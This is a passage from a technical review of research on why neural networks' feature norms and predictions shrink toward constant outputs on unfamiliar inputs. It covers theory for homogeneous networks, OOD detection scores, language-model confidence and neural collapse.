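The output is a single number whose sign gives one of two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The network is homogeneous, so doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^L. Inputs have length at most 1. Training minimises the exponential loss, exp(−y f(W; x)), by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

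**Proposition 4.1** gives a lower bound for familiar inputs. Suppose the network fits all N training examples with a margin of at least γ, so that yᵢ f(W; xᵢ) ≥ γ, and no layer can lengthen a vector by more than a factor of C₀^(1/L). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the features f_j at any layer j satisfy

E_train ‖f_j(x)‖ ≥ (1/C₀) × [γ − Õ(√(log(1/δ)/N) + C₁ log m / (Nγ))]

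Here m is the width of the network, and Õ hides constants and slowly growing factors. The layers after j can lengthen a vector by at most a factor of C₀, so an output of size γ needs a feature vector at least γ/C₀ long. The subtracted terms account for the difference between the training examples and new inputs from the same distribution, and they shrink as N grows. But C₁ must be at least C₀^(3L/2), which is 32,768 for ten layers and C₀ = 2. The guarantee is therefore weak for deep networks unless the training set is very large.

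**Theorem 4.1** gives the upper bound for unfamiliar inputs. It builds on earlier results that gradient flow favours weights with a small total size for the margin they achieve, and that the smallest such weights in deep, wide networks are nearly rank one. A rank-one matrix responds to a single direction. Suppose a smaller network could fit the data with a margin of 1. Then each layer j of the larger trained network has a rank-one projection A_j, which keeps only the part of a vector along one direction, such that

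if E_OOD ‖A_j f_j(x)‖ ≤ ε at any layer j, then E_OOD |f(W; x)| ≲ C₀ (ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L+1)/L))

If the features of unfamiliar inputs lie mostly outside the favoured direction at even one layer, the size of the final output has an upper limit. The proof limits the norm of the features at that layer, so it applies to feature norms as well as outputs.

The proof assumes that unfamiliar features miss the favoured direction. The team hypothesises that they do, because training never optimises the network for such inputs, but does not prove it. The proof also assumes that the trained weights are the best solution to the underlying optimisation problem, which is to find the smallest weights with a margin of 1. Gradient flow guarantees only a KKT point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution but may not be the best one.

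The printed bound also has a problem, because its second term does not go to zero as the network gets deeper. With C₂ = 1, the term is 1.05 for ten layers and 1.005 for a hundred, so the bound approaches C₀(ε + 1). In this setting C₀ is at least 1, because the network must turn inputs of length 1 or less into outputs of at least 1. The bound for unfamiliar outputs is therefore at least 1, the margin on the training examples, so it does not show that unfamiliar outputs are smaller. The cause seems to be a step in the proof that replaces √(C^(2/L)(L+1)/L − 1), where C is another constant, with a larger expression that lacks the −1. With C = 1, the original expression is 0.32 for ten layers and 0.10 for a hundred, which supports the intended conclusion.

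The setting also differs from an ordinary image classifier, which has biases, trains in finite steps and usually distinguishes more than two classes. A classifier with ten classes needs more than one direction, so its weight matrices cannot all be rank one. The limit on input length also matters, because scaling up an input to a homogeneous network scales up its features in proportion.

**Proposition 4.2** adds one bias b to the output. If training converges in direction, then

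b̂ ∝ Σₖ yₖ

where the sum covers only the margin points, the training examples that the network classifies least decisively. If two of three margin points have the label +1 and one has −1, the sum is 1 and the bias is positive. The OCS for the exponential loss is ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of positive labels, or 0.35 when p is two thirds. The proposition doesn't give this value. For a single number, a direction is only a sign, and the bias keeps growing throughout training. Even the sign matches the OCS only if the margin points have roughly the same mix of labels as the whole training set, which is another assumption. On this point the measured outputs are much better evidence than the theory.

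### Exceptions and normalisation layers

The paper's appendix describes two cases in which predictions moved away from the OCS. One used adversarial digits, in which a small, deliberate change to every pixel increases the classifier's loss. Their features had larger norms than those of ordinary digits at every layer measured. The team suggests that the attack aligns the features more closely with the weights, which would fit the mechanism.

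The other case involved a network that predicts age from a photograph of a face. Blurring the photographs lowered the norms and moved predictions towards the OCS, but impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image, did the opposite. The network also predicted higher ages for noisier faces, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise was full of a feature the network had learned well, and the familiarity hypothesis would predict the higher norms. How unfamiliar an image looks to a person would then be a poor guide to its norm.

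Normalisation layers rescale vectors inside the network, but they don't seem to remove the effect. The team trained otherwise identical networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither, on the digits and on CIFAR-10, and found similar trends in all of them. Batch normalisation rescales each feature with averages that stay fixed after training, so it can preserve differences between inputs. Layer normalisation rescales each input's vector by its own spread, which removes most differences in length but leaves the vector's direction largely intact. That is probably why the trend persists, since two vectors of equal length can still produce products of very different lengths at the next weight matrix if only one of them lies along the matrix's strong directions. Each normalisation step should still interrupt the build-up of shrinkage from layer to layer.

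### Where outputs diverge or level off elsewhere

Reversion seems to require high-dimensional inputs. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to compute x² from a single number between −3 and 3. The OCS for this task is 3, the average of x² over the training range, and none of the three networks described here reverted to it outside that range. A ReLU network continued in a straight line. A network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, returned about 1,100 at x = 200. A network with sigmoid units, which saturate, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

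Rocha and colleagues accept reversion as a counterexample to their claim that networks diverge outside their training data, and limit that claim to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. They note that a softmax output cannot diverge, since it always consists of probabilities. But it can still approach complete certainty in the wrong class, so being bounded doesn't explain why it would drift towards the label frequencies.

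Predictions can also become constant without the features becoming short. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses a transformer that predicts labels for rows of a table from a set of labelled example rows. If a new row is so far away that the network gives all the example rows about equal weight, the features approach one fixed vector, and every such row receives the same prediction. This result is also conditional, and the fixed vector need not be near the origin. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a transformer that had to infer a function of ten variables from 40 examples. Its predictions also levelled off at finite values as the query moved away from the training range, though a finite limit is not necessarily the OCS, as the sigmoid network shows.

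The closest replication comes from graph neural networks, which classify structures such as molecules by passing information between connected nodes. Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, found lower activations and feature norms on shifted test graphs. Norms and accuracy both fell as they randomly replaced more of the connections. The weight matrices had a few large singular values and many small ones, as the low-rank explanation requires. This evidence is correlational, like that from the image experiments, so it extends the pattern to a new kind of network but does not establish the cause.

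### Language models

The pattern is less consistent in large language models. In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and compared its internal vectors for mathematics problems with those for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. From the middle layers onward, the vectors for different tokens (words or pieces of words) were farther apart on MMLU. One early layer lengthened vectors by a median factor of 1.22 on mathematics questions and 8.49 on questions about religion, and a linear approximation of its effect on the religion questions was close to rank one. A low-rank layer can evidently either amplify or weaken unfamiliar inputs, depending on whether they lie along its strong direction.

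Sharma and colleagues trained small transformers to continue linear functions and found that the direction of the shift also mattered. When a model trained on small coefficients was tested on large ones, the distances between vectors increased, but the reverse test did not produce the same increase. The Llama result is weaker evidence against shrinkage than it seems, because questions about religion are unfamiliar only relative to the fine-tuning, and the original model was probably trained on a lot of text about religion.

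Outputs do resemble the image case in one respect. A language model predicts the next token with cross-entropy, so its OCS is the frequency of each token in the training text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the less confident predictions of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model were closer to these frequencies. But their finding concerns uncertainty in general, which also arises on familiar text.

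Stolfo and colleagues found that certain neurons in the last layer lower the model's confidence by making the internal vector longer, which is nearly the opposite of producing a short feature vector. These neurons add length in directions that barely affect the logits. The final layer normalisation then divides the whole vector by its larger spread, so the logits shrink. Other neurons shift the output directly towards or away from the token frequencies. One that they examined lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens, apparently because Pythia otherwise predicts them even more often than they occur. Pythia's default output is therefore near the OCS but not equal to it.

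### Choosing what the network falls back on

If predictions revert to the OCS, a designer can choose a loss whose OCS is a safe response. Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested this with the reward task on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets. They compared the reward network with an ordinary classifier and with an idealised agent whose confidence they had calibrated on the shifted test data. All three earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the shift grew, the reward network abstained more often, while the classifier almost never did. The reward network also earned more than the classifier by a growing margin, and came fairly close to the idealised agent.

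The ordinary classifier was a weak baseline because abstaining was never the correct answer in its training data. With these rewards, naming a class has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the probability of being right is above 0.8. A classifier that abstained below that threshold would have been a fairer comparison. The team does not present its method as the best available. The experiment does show that two networks with similar results on familiar images can behave very differently on unfamiliar ones because their losses have different constant solutions.

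A fine-tuned language model's default can depend on the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning set rather than on the whole set. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model learns a "blind guess" from fine-tuning questions it lacks the knowledge to answer, then uses that guess for other such questions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar questions, but only over B and C for unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions approached half B and half C, whereas the OCS for the whole fine-tuning set would have kept some probability on A and D.

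Open-ended trivia questions gave a similar result. After training with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels went to random questions, its use of the phrase did not depend on familiarity. Training with rewards also changed the model's default. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75 points. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when abstaining lost 3 points, and to abstain when it lost none. These experiments measured answers, not feature norms, so they extend the idea of a learned default to language models without testing whether a shrinking signal produces it.

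## Is the feature norm a measure of classifier confidence?

Engineers usually measure a classifier's confidence from its outputs, such as the maximum logit or the maximum softmax probability (MSP). In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) argue that the feature norm is also a confidence score. They prove that under certain conditions the L1 norm of a layer approaches the largest logit of a second classifier hidden inside that layer. An unfamiliar image would then have a short feature vector because the hidden classifier's confidence is low.

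They wanted a new explanation because the usual one, that cross-entropy lengthens the features of training images, doesn't cover every case. With weight decay, feature norms can fall during training, yet the norm gap remains.

### A classifier made of signs

For a single input, each ReLU amounts to multiplying a number by 1 or 0. Once the input has set all of these switches, the rest of the network above a given layer amounts to one matrix, provided that it has no biases:

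logits = C(x) a

Here a is the vector of activations at the layer, and each row of C(x) holds the effective weights for one class. Park and colleagues obtain the hidden classifier by replacing each effective weight with its sign, +1 if positive and −1 otherwise. The hidden logit for class k is b_k · a, where b_k is the row of signs for that class. This product adds the activations whose weights were replaced with +1 and subtracts the others.

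ReLU activations are never negative, so their L1 norm is simply their sum. The hidden logit for a class equals this sum if the signs are +1 for every active unit and −1 for every inactive one. In general, the difference obeys

0 ≤ ‖a‖₁ − b_k · a ≤ ‖a‖∞ × ‖sign(a) − b_k‖₁

where ‖a‖∞ is the largest activation and sign(a) is +1 for active units and −1 for inactive ones. Each mismatched sign adds 2 to the last factor. With activations of (3, 0, 2, 0), three possible rows of signs give these results:

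| Class signs | Hidden logit | L1 norm | Gap | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, −1 (all match) | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, −1, −1, −1 (third flipped) | 3 − 2 = 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| +1, −1, +1, +1 (fourth flipped) | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 × 2 = 6 |

The last row shows that matching signs are sufficient but not necessary, since an inactive unit adds nothing, whatever its sign. The bound can also be very loose. If a tenth of the signs are wrong in a layer of 512 units, the bound is about 102 times the largest activation. If half the units are active and those units average a quarter of the largest activation, the norm is only 64 times the largest activation.

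Training should make the signs agree, because it turns the activations towards the effective weights of the correct class and away from those of other classes. Park and colleagues checked this in a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. During training, the hidden classifiers became more accurate and more confident, sign mismatches became rarer, and the gap between the norm and the hidden logit narrowed.

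### From low confidence to a short vector

The hidden classifier can differ greatly from the network's own, because weights of 0.01 and 5 both become +1. Suppose a class has weights of 1 and 0.01, and an image activates the two units at strengths 1 and 9. The network's logit is 1.09, but the hidden logit and the norm are both 10.

In earlier layers, the hidden classifier also changes with the image, because the switches in the layers above do too. The hidden logits for images of a cat and a lorry may therefore come from different sets of signs, which makes them hard to compare. This problem doesn't arise at the penultimate layer, where C(x) is the matrix of class weights.

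A low hidden logit doesn't guarantee a small norm either. Suppose two classes have opposite signs, (+1, −1, +1, −1) and (−1, +1, −1, +1). An unfamiliar image with activations (3, 3, 3, 3) has a hidden logit of 0 for both classes but a norm of 12, compared with 5 for the familiar image in the table. Park and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the unfamiliar image's largest hidden logit is "sufficiently small". To guarantee a smaller norm than the familiar image's, that logit must be lower than the familiar image's hidden logit by more than the bound on the gap, which is 12 here.

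They rely on two earlier learning-theory papers for the assumption that confidence is lower on unfamiliar inputs. *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (2021) shows that open-set learning is possible under mild assumptions, but its result is for classifiers with an extra output for unknown inputs, which ordinary classifiers lack. The other is a conference paper that was extended in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). There, Fang, Li and colleagues ask when a detector's error will approach the best achievable error as the training set grows, for every permitted distribution of unfamiliar inputs. They prove several impossibility results, including some for cases where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. They also find conditions under which far shifts are learnable, and conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere.

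Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive under a different standard, non-uniform learnability. But all of these theorems concern whether a suitable learning algorithm exists, not whether a network trained with plain cross-entropy will have low hidden logits for unfamiliar inputs.

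That premise is therefore empirical, and it held in at least one test. When Park and colleagues used the largest hidden logit of a ResNet-18 to separate CIFAR-10 from five other datasets, AUROC averaged 94.2%. This result doesn't explain why the hidden confidence is low on those datasets, which may be because familiar features are missing or because the signal shrinks from layer to layer.

### Five ways to label the same images

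The theorem does not depend on what the labels mean, so Park and colleagues predicted that the norm would detect unfamiliar images in any network that learns to tell labels apart. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under five labelling schemes and used the L1 norm of the last hidden layer to separate CIFAR-10 from six unfamiliar datasets.

| Labels | Are norms larger for training images than for unfamiliar ones? | Does this carry over to new CIFAR-10 images? |
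|---|---|---|
| True classes | Yes | Yes |
| A separate label for each image, shared by its altered copies | Yes | Yes |
| A separate label for each image, with no altered copies | Yes | No |
| One of two labels at random | Yes | No |
| The same label for every image | No | There is no separation to carry over |

Most surprisingly, the norm still separated memorised images from unfamiliar ones when the network was trained on random labels. These labels have nothing to do with what an image shows, so the network could only memorise them. For this network, a "familiar" image was one in the training set, so a new photograph of a cat was unfamiliar even though the network had trained on thousands of cats.

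The separation carried over to new images only when the images that shared a label also had related content. Altered copies of an image were related enough, so class names were not needed. Park and colleagues conclude that learning to tell labels apart corresponds to memorisation, and that learning what images with the same label have in common corresponds to generalisation. A norm gap between *training* images and unfamiliar ones may therefore be a poor guide to the norms of new images from the same classes. The evidence for the general rule is narrow, because it comes from one architecture and one dataset, and only one of the five schemes gave the network nothing to tell apart.

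They also related detection to activation entropy, which measures how evenly a unit divides its time between being active and inactive. For a unit that is active on a share p of the familiar images, it is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

A unit's entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the unit is active on half of the images. It is 0.20 when the unit is active on 5% of them, and zero when the unit is always on or always off. Training on several labels should raise the entropy, because the hidden classifier has different signs for different classes, so a given unit should be on for some classes and off for others. When every image has the same label, all images share the same target signs.

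The measurements agreed with this. In the four networks with more than one label, average entropy rose during training and detection improved. The fifth network showed no consistent relation between the two. Both could rise simply because training progresses, so the correlation does not establish that varied activation causes better detection. The norm also captures only part of the activation pattern, since an inactive unit adds zero to it. Park and colleagues therefore propose a "negative-aware norm" that takes account of inactive units.

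### Short vectors for difficult familiar images

If the norm measures confidence, it should also predict errors on familiar images. Draganov and colleagues tested this in their SimCLR and SimSiam networks. They sorted the images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet into up to twenty groups by norm, and classified each image by the labels of its nearest neighbours. Accuracy rose steadily with the norm.

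People also found the images with short vectors harder to classify, since the roughly 50 people who had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image for an earlier dataset agreed less on them. A short vector may therefore belong to an unclear photograph of a known class, which a detector would wrongly reject as unfamiliar. Draganov and colleagues leave open whether anyone can prove a bound that links an image's norm to its chance of correct classification or its distance from the training data.

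### The norm inside logit scores

The norm also enters the standard confidence scores directly. One of these is the energy score, the logarithm of exp(logit_1) + … + exp(logit_K), which acts as a smooth version of the maximum logit. In the earlier example with three class weights 120 degrees apart, a feature vector that points towards class 1 has these scores:

| Feature norm | Maximum logit | Energy score | MSP |
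|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.09 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.00 | 0.9999994 |
| 20 | 20 | 20.00 | 0.9999999999998 |

Without biases, the maximum logit is proportional to the norm along any fixed direction where the top logit is positive. The energy score also grows with the norm here, because the three class weights sum to zero.

Ding and colleagues derive general bounds on the length of the logit vector. It is at least the feature norm times the smallest singular value of the class weight matrix, and at most the feature norm times the largest. The upper bound means that a short feature vector keeps every logit small. The lower bound is effectively zero when there are more feature dimensions than classes, because some directions in feature space are then orthogonal to all the class weights.

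### What softmax removes

The maximum logit often detects unfamiliar inputs better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP). A common explanation is that softmax removes information about magnitude when it normalises the logits. Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, suggest that softmax removes much of the information about the feature norm. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) gives a similar explanation, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) describes the effect as compression.

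Softmax cancels a constant added to every logit but not a factor that multiplies them, so a longer feature vector brings the probabilities closer to certainty, as Yu and colleagues note. The claim that softmax cancels magnitude is therefore wrong if taken literally.

Softmax loses information about the norm by saturating. From the definitions,

log MSP = maximum logit − energy score

For a confident input, the two scores on the right are almost equal, so nearly all of their growth cancels. Going from a norm of 10 to a norm of 20 raises each of them by 10 but raises MSP by only 0.0000006. In 32-bit arithmetic, MSP in this example rounds to exactly 1 once the norm passes about 12, so all longer vectors get the same MSP.

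Rounding explains only part of the difference. With exact arithmetic, MSP would still rank vectors that point in the same direction by their norms, and a detector needs only a ranking. But MSP depends mainly on the gap between the top two logits, whereas the maximum logit score uses only the top one. Suppose one vector has norm 10 and points at class 1, while another has norm 16 and points 40 degrees away from class 1, towards class 2. Their logits are (10, −5, −5) and (12.3, 2.8, −15.0). The longer vector has the higher maximum logit, but the shorter one has the higher MSP because it is farther from the boundary between classes.

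*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed the maximum logit as a baseline for large datasets, for a reason that does not involve the norm. When there are many classes, some are very similar and split the probability. If a familiar photograph has a logit of 10 for each of two dog breeds, its MSP cannot exceed 0.5, but its maximum logit is still 10.

The constant that softmax removes may not matter much in some models. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports logits from CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Familiar ImageNet photographs and unfamiliar iNaturalist ones often had similar average logits, but the familiar photographs had a higher top logit and lower values for the other classes. CLIP computes its logits from cosines, so feature norms cannot explain this difference.

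### Separating cosine from norm

Zhang and Xiang split the maximum logit into the feature norm and the largest cosine between the feature vector and any class weight. They treat all class weights as equally long, so the maximum logit is proportional to the product of the two. They tested each part on a WRN-40-2, a widened ResNet, trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives the average AUROC over six far-shifted datasets for three training losses. Focal loss puts more weight on difficult images, and centre loss adds a penalty for features far from their class mean. The last column gives the AUROC for a weighted sum of cosine and norm.

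| Training loss | MSP | Maximum logit | Cosine alone | Norm alone | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.2% | 81.0% | 81.8% | 56.9% | 82.3% |
| Focal loss | 82.1% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 43.9% | 83.1% |
| Cross-entropy with centre loss | 74.9% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 64.9% | 80.3% |

In these networks, almost all of the ability to detect unfamiliar images came from the cosine. The norm was only slightly better than chance under cross-entropy and worse than chance under focal loss, where unfamiliar images tended to have longer vectors. MSP also beat the maximum logit under focal loss. These results count against the idea that the maximum logit outperforms MSP mainly because it preserves the norm. Under cross-entropy, the maximum logit led by nearly five points even though the norm alone was a poor detector.

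The weighted sum of the cosine and the norm still beat the cosine alone by 0.6 to 1.6 points. The gain was largest under focal loss, where the norm was least useful by itself. The norm may help to rank images with similar cosines even when it ranks the whole set badly.

How much the norm contributes also depends heavily on training. When Zhang and Xiang combined centre loss with a cosine classifier, whose training logits depend only on direction, the norm reached 89.9% and the cosine fell to 77.4%. The weak results in the table therefore do not show that the norm is an inherently poor signal.

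Several other methods rely more on direction. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses only the cosine between an input's features and the nearest class mean, partly because unfamiliar inputs can have large norms. Dropping the logits also prevents classes with longer weights or larger biases from giving higher scores to the inputs assigned to them, a problem that Zhang and Xiang's simplification leaves out. *Classifier-head Informed Feature Masking and Prototype-based Logit Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) keeps the logits but flattens the softmax output when the features point away from the predicted class's prototype.

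*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) removes the norm for a different reason. Its detector estimates how common a feature vector is among familiar inputs. A perfect picture of a cat may have an exceptionally long vector. A confidence score would treat that length as a sign of familiarity, but this detector could reject the picture because the length is rare. Scaling all vectors to the same length before estimating their density avoids this error and greatly improved detection of far shifts.

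Logit-based scores cannot detect an unfamiliar image that produces confident logits, so *CORE* (2026) also scores the part of the feature vector that is orthogonal to the class weights. The feature norm combines this part with the part that lies along the weights:

‖h‖² = ‖aligned part‖² + ‖orthogonal part‖²

A vector with an aligned part of length 5 and no orthogonal part has norm 5, and so does a vector with an aligned part of length 3 and an orthogonal part of length 4. If their aligned parts point the same way, each logit of the first vector is 5/3 times the matching logit of the second.

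## Does neural collapse explain the norm gap?

Several researchers have used neural collapse to explain the norm gap. On their account, the features of familiar images spread out into the simplex, while those of unfamiliar images are not part of this arrangement and stay near the origin. Neural collapse alone doesn't establish this, because it describes only the features of training images.

### Equal lengths around a common centre

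Let μ_c be the average feature vector of class c and μ_G the average over all C classes. In a collapsed network, the distance ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ is the same for every class, and the cosine between any two centred means is −1/(C − 1). For ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees.

The norm gap concerns distances from the origin instead. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, point out that adding the same vector α to every feature and subtracting Wα from the biases, where W is the matrix of class weights, leaves the logits unchanged. The logits alone therefore don't determine how far the features as a whole lie from the origin. If the features come out of a ReLU, they cannot be centred on the origin, because no coordinate is ever negative.

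*Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) shows that, in a simplified model with non-negative features, the best arrangement places the class means at right angles to one another. If there are ten such means, each of length 10, their average has length 10/√10, or about 3.16. An unfamiliar image whose features landed exactly on that average would have about a third of the norm of a familiar one. With 1,000 classes, it would have about 3%. In this idealised case, then, the average is close to the origin when there are many classes. *BootOOD* is also right, in this case, to treat equal norms across classes as a consequence of collapse.

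But a collapsed network could place an unseen image at the centre, on a class mean or far beyond all the class means, and its training features would be the same in each case.

### The balance between weights and features

Most theory about collapse uses the unconstrained features model, which *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) introduced. The model ignores every layer before the last and treats the feature vector of each training image as a free variable, as if the network could put it anywhere. Zhu and colleagues give the features their own penalty and minimise

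cross-entropy + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖²

The rows of W are the class weights, the columns of H are the training features, and ‖·‖² is the sum of all squared entries. (A penalty on the biases plays no part in what follows.) Let G be the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits WH. At a minimum, the gradients for W and H are both zero:

G Hᵀ + λ_W W = 0

Wᵀ G + λ_H H = 0

Multiply the first equation by Wᵀ on the left and the second by Hᵀ on the right. Both now contain the term Wᵀ G Hᵀ, so the remaining terms must be equal:

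λ_W Wᵀ W = λ_H H Hᵀ

Adding up the diagonal entries on each side gives λ_W‖W‖² = λ_H‖H‖². The classifier and the features pay exactly the same total penalty. Zhu and colleagues also prove that with n images in each class, and at least as many feature dimensions as classes, the best solution is a simplex in which every training feature is a multiple of its class weight:

h = √(λ_W / (n λ_H)) × w

The balance doesn't fix the lengths by itself, since it also holds when W and H are both zero. The cross-entropy supplies the rest. With three classes of 100 images each, the solutions are:

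| λ_W | λ_H | Length of class weights | Length of features | Probability of correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.000025 | 1.33 | 2.66 | 0.99 |
| 0.0025 | 0.000025 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.995 |

Cutting only the feature penalty to a quarter lengthens the features and shortens the weights. Cutting both penalties to a quarter lengthens the features and the weights. All three solutions have the same angles, so the simplex shape does not require any particular length.

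Strong enough penalties remove the simplex. In this example, the optimal weights and features are all zero once 3√(n λ_W λ_H) reaches 1. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) derives a similar balance for squared error, where the same kind of threshold applies with the number of classes in place of the 3.

In practice, training penalises the weights of all layers rather than the features themselves. Zhu and colleagues argue that this still limits the features' size indirectly, because bounded inputs and small weights cannot produce large features. They also trained ResNet-18 on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and saw collapse with three optimisers. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) objects that theoretical results about weight decay describe optimal or nearly optimal solutions of oversimplified models, and ignore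 how the optimiser reaches them.

Even if the model describes training features perfectly, it has no variable for an image outside the training set, whether that image is a new photograph of a cat or a photograph of a lorry. Zhu and colleagues found that training features collapse even when the labels are random. In Park and colleagues' random-label network, the norm gap did not extend to new CIFAR-10 images. They did not report whether that network had collapsed, but if it had, then collapse on the training set would not be enough to lengthen the features of new images from the same dataset.

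### Do unfamiliar features get left behind?

Liu and Qin try to extend the pattern to unseen images in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*. They first prove that if each class's features shrink onto their mean, and each centred mean lines up with its class weight, then every centred training feature must converge to a multiple of its class weight. They add that the features need sufficient length to form a simplex. They expect new images from the training classes to follow the same trend, and unfamiliar images to remain closer to the origin because they "lack the incentive to expand in space".

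Only the alignment with the class weights follows from collapse. Collapse doesn't require the features to be long, because a simplex can have any size, as the numerical case shows. Cross-entropy and the penalties set that size. The last step, about unfamiliar images, is a hypothesis. No term in the loss pushes the features of those images away from the origin, but the images pass through the same weights as the training images, so training moves their features too. For example, the features of a fox that looks like a cat could move far from the origin along with those of the cats.

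Much of the evidence concerns the direction of features rather than their norm. Liu and Qin followed a ResNet-18 through training on CIFAR-10 and measured the average cosine between each centred feature and the weight vector of its predicted class. The cosine was higher for CIFAR-10 images than for the house numbers of SVHN, and the difference appeared early, long before full collapse. For norms, a plot for an off-the-shelf ResNet-18 shows larger L1 norms for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the L1 norm alone separated familiar images from five unfamiliar datasets with AUROCs between 68.3% and 90.9%. These two results show a norm gap in particular networks but don't connect its size to the degree of collapse.

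If collapse produced the gap, one would expect the norm to help more in networks whose familiar features cluster more tightly. Liu and Qin found the opposite in one comparison, where they combined the norm with a score based on direction. Adding the norm raised average AUROC from 84.4% to 88.6% in the ResNet-50, but left it at 90.5% in the CIFAR-10 network, which had tighter clusters. They concede that the L1 norm doesn't capture closeness to the origin well in the CIFAR-10 network. The two networks also differ in dataset, size and accuracy, however, and the norm has less to add when the direction score is already strong.

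### Near the origin in the class subspace

In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2024) instead make a claim about angles, proposing that as training continues, the average feature of an unfamiliar dataset becomes orthogonal to every class mean. They call this a fifth property of neural collapse and measure it by the average absolute cosine between the unfamiliar mean and the class means, which should approach zero.

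Orthogonal vectors can be long. Suppose the class means lie along the first two of three axes. A familiar image has features (10, 0, 1) and an unfamiliar one (0, 0, 12). The unfamiliar vector has the larger norm, 12 against 10.05. If one keeps only the first two coordinates, the familiar vector still has length 10 and the unfamiliar one has length 0. The NECO score is the share of a vector's length that survives such a projection:

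NECO(x) = ‖P h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

Here P projects onto the principal components of the training features, the directions in which those features vary most. The score is 0.995 for the familiar vector and 0 for the unfamiliar one. An unfamiliar image can therefore lie at the origin of the class subspace without having a small feature norm.

To test the claim, Ben Ammar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 350 epochs and a vision transformer for 6,000 steps on CIFAR-10, and measured the cosines for CIFAR-100 and SVHN at intervals during training. The cosines became small in both networks, and much smaller in the transformer. A transformer pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet had cosines of at most about 0.2 before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, and they fell only slightly during fine-tuning. In plots of the transformer's first two principal components, the CIFAR-10 classes formed separate clusters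 and the unfamiliar images gathered around the origin, but these plots don't show how long their feature vectors are in the full space.

ReLU may explain part of the difference between the two networks. ResNet-18's features are never negative, so two of its vectors are orthogonal only if no unit is active in both. The mean of unfamiliar inputs could therefore be orthogonal to every class mean only if its active units were inactive for all known classes. If every unit is active for some known class, that mean would have to be zero. Strict orthogonality in a ReLU network would thus be nearly the same as the absence of familiar features that Dietterich and Guyer describe, and it would imply short vectors. A vision transformer's features can be negative, so its unfamiliar vectors can be orthogonal to the class means and still be long.

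NECO's theorem assumes the orthogonality rather than deriving it. It also assumes tight clusters and the simplex, and concludes that the *mean* of the unfamiliar features has a score of zero. One lemma in the proof is wrong because projection does not generally preserve right angles. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but both become 1 when only the first coordinate is kept. The conclusion still holds if the projection keeps exactly the subspace that the class means span. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that a zero score for the mean doesn't imply a zero score for each image. For example, unfamiliar features at (6, 0) and (−6, 0) average to zero, though each lies entirely in the class subspace.

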